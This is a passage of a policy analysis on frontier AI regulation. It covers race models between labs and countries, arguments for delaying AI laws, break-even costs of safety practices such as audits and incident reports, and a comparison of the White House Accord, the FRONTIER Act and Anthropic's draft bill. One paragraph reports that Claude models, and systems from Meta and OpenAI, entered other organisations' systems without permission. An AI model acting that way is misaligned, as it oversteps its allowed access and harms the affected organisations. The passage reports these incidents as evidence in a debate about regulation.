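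At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the government can rule out productivity below the assumed value, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers takes only 4.1% of that value and also leaves an 8% risk. Evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore very useful here, because it can make an impossible promise feasible or reduce what customers lose under a feasible one.

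If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling protects against danger by using up more of the lead. Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how companies use their computing power keep the dates the same and let the risk vary. If safety research yielded nothing, minimum shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule about older models would raise it by 16.8, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models without learning how to control them.

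The numbers are judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month deadline from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan sets the assumed productivity so that a year's pause cuts the risk in the model from 75% to 40%, the level the project expects under a strict safety regime. A government told that it needs "69% of the assumed productivity" would still not know whether it had that much.

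Other forecasters put the danger much lower, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Gan's thresholds of 57% and 69% stay the same at these lower estimates, because the scenario tightens the ceiling in proportion to the danger, but the benefit shrinks. By the same formulas, if full speed carried a 10% risk, the learn-first policy would cut it to about 0.6%. Customers would lose as much as before, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

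The model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline, and the result is sensitive to that number. If the rival could catch up in six months, the same ceiling would require at least 17.2 / 24 ≈ 72% of the assumed productivity instead of 57%.

### When the rival responds

Several models from 2025 and 2026 include the rival's choices. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three competing laboratories in the same setting. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. Under a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months with a 4.1% risk. Gan sets the strength of competition to reproduce the 18 months, so that figure is not a prediction, and the size of the gap depends on this choice. The gap still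 suggests how much laboratories could gain from a limit that binds them all.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also applies the model to the voluntary federal accord of September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety. They also find that above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value.

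Models differ on whether greater danger slows a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they keep pace with safety research. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals race at an expected loss. A likely reason is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway will suffer the catastrophe whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm's restraint can change what its rival does.

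Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models until release. A confidential report to a government office doesn't solve this problem, because the firm's competitors don't see it.

Better visibility can also hurt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which stopping is permanent and firms learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. Each firm wants to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. This resembles the two states waiting for each other to regulate, except that development continues while the firms wait. If the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm then loses less by waiting for confirmation. To help, detection has to be fast enough that stopping first is safe.

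Countries face the same problem with more at stake. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that starts six months behind the leader. At first, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country can therefore pause alone for a while, but not indefinitely.

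This paper also weakens the case for the ceiling in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. When the model includes a racing follower, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the total chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up by building very capable models of its own. A legislature that considered only domestic companies would judge the rule a success.

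Both countries would gain from pausing together, provided that each could detect cheating in time to respond. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" proposes such a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Gan objects that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that breaks the agreement can reach the frozen frontier faster every month. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start and only 5.74 after two years. In month 18.9, this time falls below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret advance then costs more than the agreement is worth. These figures rest on assumed national payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, a little over halfway through Plan A's five years.

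## Which parts of frontier AI safety practice the models favour codifying now

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), uses option theory directly to argue against passing AI bills. It discusses the "pacing problem", the common worry that AI changes faster than the law. Rinehart thinks a widening gap between the two is often a reason to wait. A regulator holds a real option, because it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows where the problems are.

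In the models, a rule that reduces flexibility has to be worth more than the flexibility lost. Rinehart instead counts the value of flexibility as part of a new regulation's total value.

The argument for waiting depends on four premises: the government can still act later, delay brings information, a rule is costly to undo, and harm in the meantime is small or already covered by law.

### Testing Rinehart's premises

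Events since February 2025 partly support Rinehart's view that lawmakers keep the power to act later. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws after the article appeared. The main threat to that power is now the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would stop states from adding new duties. One of its sponsors, Scott Peters, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". Rinehart could reply that Congress can repeal a ban on state laws as easily as it passed one, and that speculative risks should be handled at the federal level anyway. But keeping the option to regulate would then depend on Congress acting when it should, and Congress seems more likely than California's legislature to fail to do so.

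Whether waiting brings information depends partly on how people learn about harm, as Gans showed, and partly on who sees the evidence. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order letting the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if developers volunteer (Newsday, 2026). Officials are therefore learning without a statute, which is the best argument that waiting can bring information. Legislators may not be learning much, though. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews because Congress needs it to write a law.

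Federal AI policy fits poorly with the premise that rules are hard to undo. Trump revoked Biden's mandatory review requirement on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the June order brought back a voluntary version, as PPC Land (2026) reports. A defender of waiting can answer that repeal doesn't undo every effect of a rule. Another AEI article recalls the early rules that made a man with a flag accompany a locomotive on the road. People got used to slow locomotives, and when the rules ended many did not get out of the way in time. This is a real harm of rules that restrict how people use a technology, but it is a poor argument against incident reports, which don't prevent anyone from finding out how a model behaves.

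Rinehart supports the fourth premise by pointing to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. Since then, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, according to Mascellino. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. California's attorney general did use existing law to sue OpenAI over an incident that the state's AI statute didn't cover, and most of the known damage was repairable.

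But lawsuits and recalls come after the harm, so they offer little protection against an engineered pathogen. Rinehart says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". Someone who believes that should want developers to report what they detect, because a product recall is unlikely to reveal that a model can help design a weapon.

The premises hold for some safety practices and fail for others, so a legislature needs to judge the practices separately.

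### Break-even analysis and what compliance costs

In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI rules because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be near-existential. They consider break-even analysis, real options and the precautionary principle as alternatives. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and treat regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. These recommendations conflict if the cautious rule is hard to change, but not if the government adopts rules it can easily revise and keeps checking whether they work, which Gibson and Tang also recommend.

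Break-even analysis is a way to calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. An analyst can do this without knowing how likely the harm is.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) put the net cost of AI rules in general to British business at £29.7 million a year. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion, rules at that price would break even if they lowered its yearly probability by about one in 34,000. The assessment covers far more companies than the frontier developers, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of frontier safety rules. A related evidence report for the UK government warns that compliance costs leave out other effects, such as higher prices, the burden on small firms and changes in consumers' trust.

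Rinehart acknowledges that companies face uncertainty while regulators keep the option to act later, and suggests that this is one reason Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps.

These costs are small compared with what frontier developers spend. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If an audit cost $5 million a year, which is a guess, three years of audits would cost at most 1.5% of that spending. For developers in the bill's top tier, which starts at $10 billion, the share would be at most 0.15%.

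### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone can download published model weights, copy them and run them on their own or rented computers. The copies run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch them off. If someone later discovers that the model can help make a weapon, the developer can fix its own version but not the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A government could order websites to delete the weights, but copies would remain on private disks and in other countries. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, though the thief may not share them.

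For published weights, the early-harm probability (q) has to include harm that becomes unavoidable before the legislature decides again, even if it happens later. A model whose weights are published in 2027 might help a terrorist in 2031, and a law passed in 2029 would come too late to prevent it. So q is higher for published weights than for models that stay on a company's servers, perhaps several times higher.

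Emergency powers have the same limit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a developer's own use or release of a model, but the order would not affect copies that other people already hold.

The case for acting early applies to models that are clearly more capable than anything already available. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it adds little risk if an equally capable model is already public. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model and let companies use one without sending their data to a developer. Limiting the rule to the more capable models makes it narrower and less burdensome.

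### Eight practices and their price

The following estimates apply break-even analysis to a legislature that can adopt a practice now or decide in two years. As in the main example, the danger is real with probability p = 2%, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion (L). If a real danger has a 2% chance of striking each year, q is about 4%, and the expected loss during the wait is

0.02 × 0.04 × $1 trillion = $800 million

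A legislature that adopts a practice and repeals it two years later cannot get back the set-up cost or the two years of running costs. Ignoring interest, acting now is better if

share of harm prevented × p × q × L > set-up cost + 2 × yearly cost

Outside audits would cost each of five developers $5 million a year, plus $5 million once for preparation. Over two years, the industry would spend 25 + 2 × 25 = $75 million. If audits prevented 15% of the early harm, they would save $120 million, so the legislature should act now. The cost equals the savings when p is about 1.3%.

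The costs and shares of harm prevented in the table are judgments for five large developers together. The 20% value of q for weights is also a judgment. The recoverable share is the part of ten years' cost that repeal after two years would save. The costs include delays, assuming that each year's new models are worth $10 billion a year more to society than the ones they replace, and that published weights account for $5 billion of that. Tests appear twice because their value depends on whether the developer keeps the weights.

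| Practice | Set-up / yearly cost ($m) | Recoverable share | Information produced | q | Share of early harm prevented | Adopt now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | 2 / 1 | 67% | Much | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Incident reports | 10 / 5 | 67% | Much | 4% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Publishing a framework | 5 / 5 | 73% | Some | 4% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Tests before publishing weights, with a 30-day wait | 20 / 440 | 80% | Much | 20% | 50% | 0.9% |
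| Security of weights | 500 / 100 | 53% | Little | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Outside audits | 25 / 25 | 73% | Much | 4% | 15% | 1.3% |
| Tests before other releases, with no wait | 50 / 75 | 75% | Much | 4% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Thresholds that stop a release | 50 / 500 | 79% | Little | 4% | 60% | 4.4% |
| Licences for developers | 500 / 1,750 | 78% | Some | 4% | 70% | 14% |

With p at 2%, a legislature should adopt everything except legal thresholds and licences. The shares overlap, so nobody should add them up.

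Whistleblower protection costs a company very little and brings out information the company would rather hide. Incident reports are nearly as cheap because developers already have to investigate their own failures. The calculation undervalues both because it counts only the harm they prevent directly. The expected loss from the danger as a whole is 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. If incident reports helped legislators write a later rule that prevented another 0.1% of that loss, they would repay the $20 million the industry spent on them.

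Requiring developers to publish a safety framework adds little burden, mainly because most large developers already publish one. A company can comply with vague text, so the requirement prevents only a small share of the harm. A statute that prescribed the contents in detail might prevent more, but would be more likely to make today's mistakes hard to correct.

Security of weights has the lowest recoverable share, because a company can't resell a hardened data centre or recover the cost of redesigning who has access to what. Most frameworks already promise some protection against theft, so part of this cost would arise without a law. The case for acting now depends on q being 20%. If q were 4%, as for the other practices, security would be worth adopting now only if p were above 5.8%, and tests before publishing weights only if p were above 4.5%, so waiting would be better for both.

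The case for requiring outside audits now is close. If audits cost twice as much, the threshold would rise to 2.5% and the legislature should wait. But few people have experience auditing a frontier developer, and a mature auditing profession may not develop if the legislature waits for one.

Computing time is a minor expense in testing, as the $168 cost of a run on AISI's hardest network suggests. Most of the money goes to designing tests and employing people who can interpret them. Mandatory delay is much more expensive than testing. The June executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the May draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. If the window held up every new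 generation of models, it would cost society about $2.5 billion a year at 90 days, $820 million at 30 and $380 million at 14. Adding a 30-day wait to tests before ordinary releases would raise the threshold from 1.3% to 11.5%.

If legislators wrote a threshold for stopping releases into law now, they would probably put it in the wrong place, because developers still set their own ad hoc. The cost estimate assumes that the rule mistakenly stops one of the five developers for six months during the two years. A law can avoid some of this cost by requiring companies to comply with the thresholds they set themselves, as California's does. Licences are assumed to delay every model, including harmless ones, by 60 days, and that delay accounts for most of their cost. A government that postpones licensing can still hire experts and build laboratories in the meantime, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

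Many of these verdicts change under other plausible values. A legislator who puts p at 1% should wait on security, audits and ordinary tests, while one who puts it at 5% should adopt legal thresholds now. The size of the disaster matters even more. At $100 billion, every figure in the last column is ten times as high, and only whistleblower protection still breaks even. At $10 trillion, even licences are worth adopting now. Incident reports are less sensitive than they appear in the table, because even with a $100 billion disaster they would cover their cost by improving a later rule by one percentage point.

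### What Washington is doing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers some of these practices but does not make them law. Each company agreed to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures. Trump called the accord morally binding, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

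In December the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

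The accord therefore starts with audits, which are a close call in the table, and leaves out cheaper duties. None of its four layers requires a company to protect whistleblowers or report incidents to the government. The auditors' findings go to the board, so Congress would have to ask for them if it wanted to see how the audits turned out before codifying them.

The FRONTIER Act matches the table more closely. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes published frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports for large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike California's definition of an incident, the bill's includes theft of weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. The summary does not list whistleblower protection, which is the cheapest practice.

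| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Each company hires an auditor | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce Department order that expires after 45 or 90 days | Court order at the Commerce Department's request |
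| State frontier safety laws | No effect | Blocks new duties | Overrides them |

The bill licenses verifiers but lets developers release models without a licence, which avoids most of the delay. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, expects verifiers to compete on rigour, speed and price, since the Commerce Department could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Competition on speed and price could also favour lenient verifiers, so the arrangement depends on the department noticing them.

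Several of the bill's provisions would keep options open. Emergency orders expire unless the department makes a fresh finding, and the department must review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. Other provisions would close options. Officials may raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power and spending that decide which developers the law covers. If they learned that smaller models were dangerous, they would need a new act of Congress to lower the thresholds.

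The rules on releasing weights are also weak. A developer that releases an existing model's weights may have to reassess its risks and publish a report, but it can publish the report at the same moment as the weights, too late to prevent the release. Verifiers must judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the NPV test. That test may be good enough for a model on a company's servers, but for an irreversible release it leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

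Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause (K in the timing condition), but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available (pqL).

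A court hearing protects companies from a government that abuses its powers. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that risk in mind, after the administration targeted the company. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and states could not do so instead. If the evaluators proved too lenient, the government would find out but could not respond without new legislation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the language on state laws after the criticism. Letting the department set standards for evaluators later would cost companies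 little today and would let the government use what the first audits revealed.
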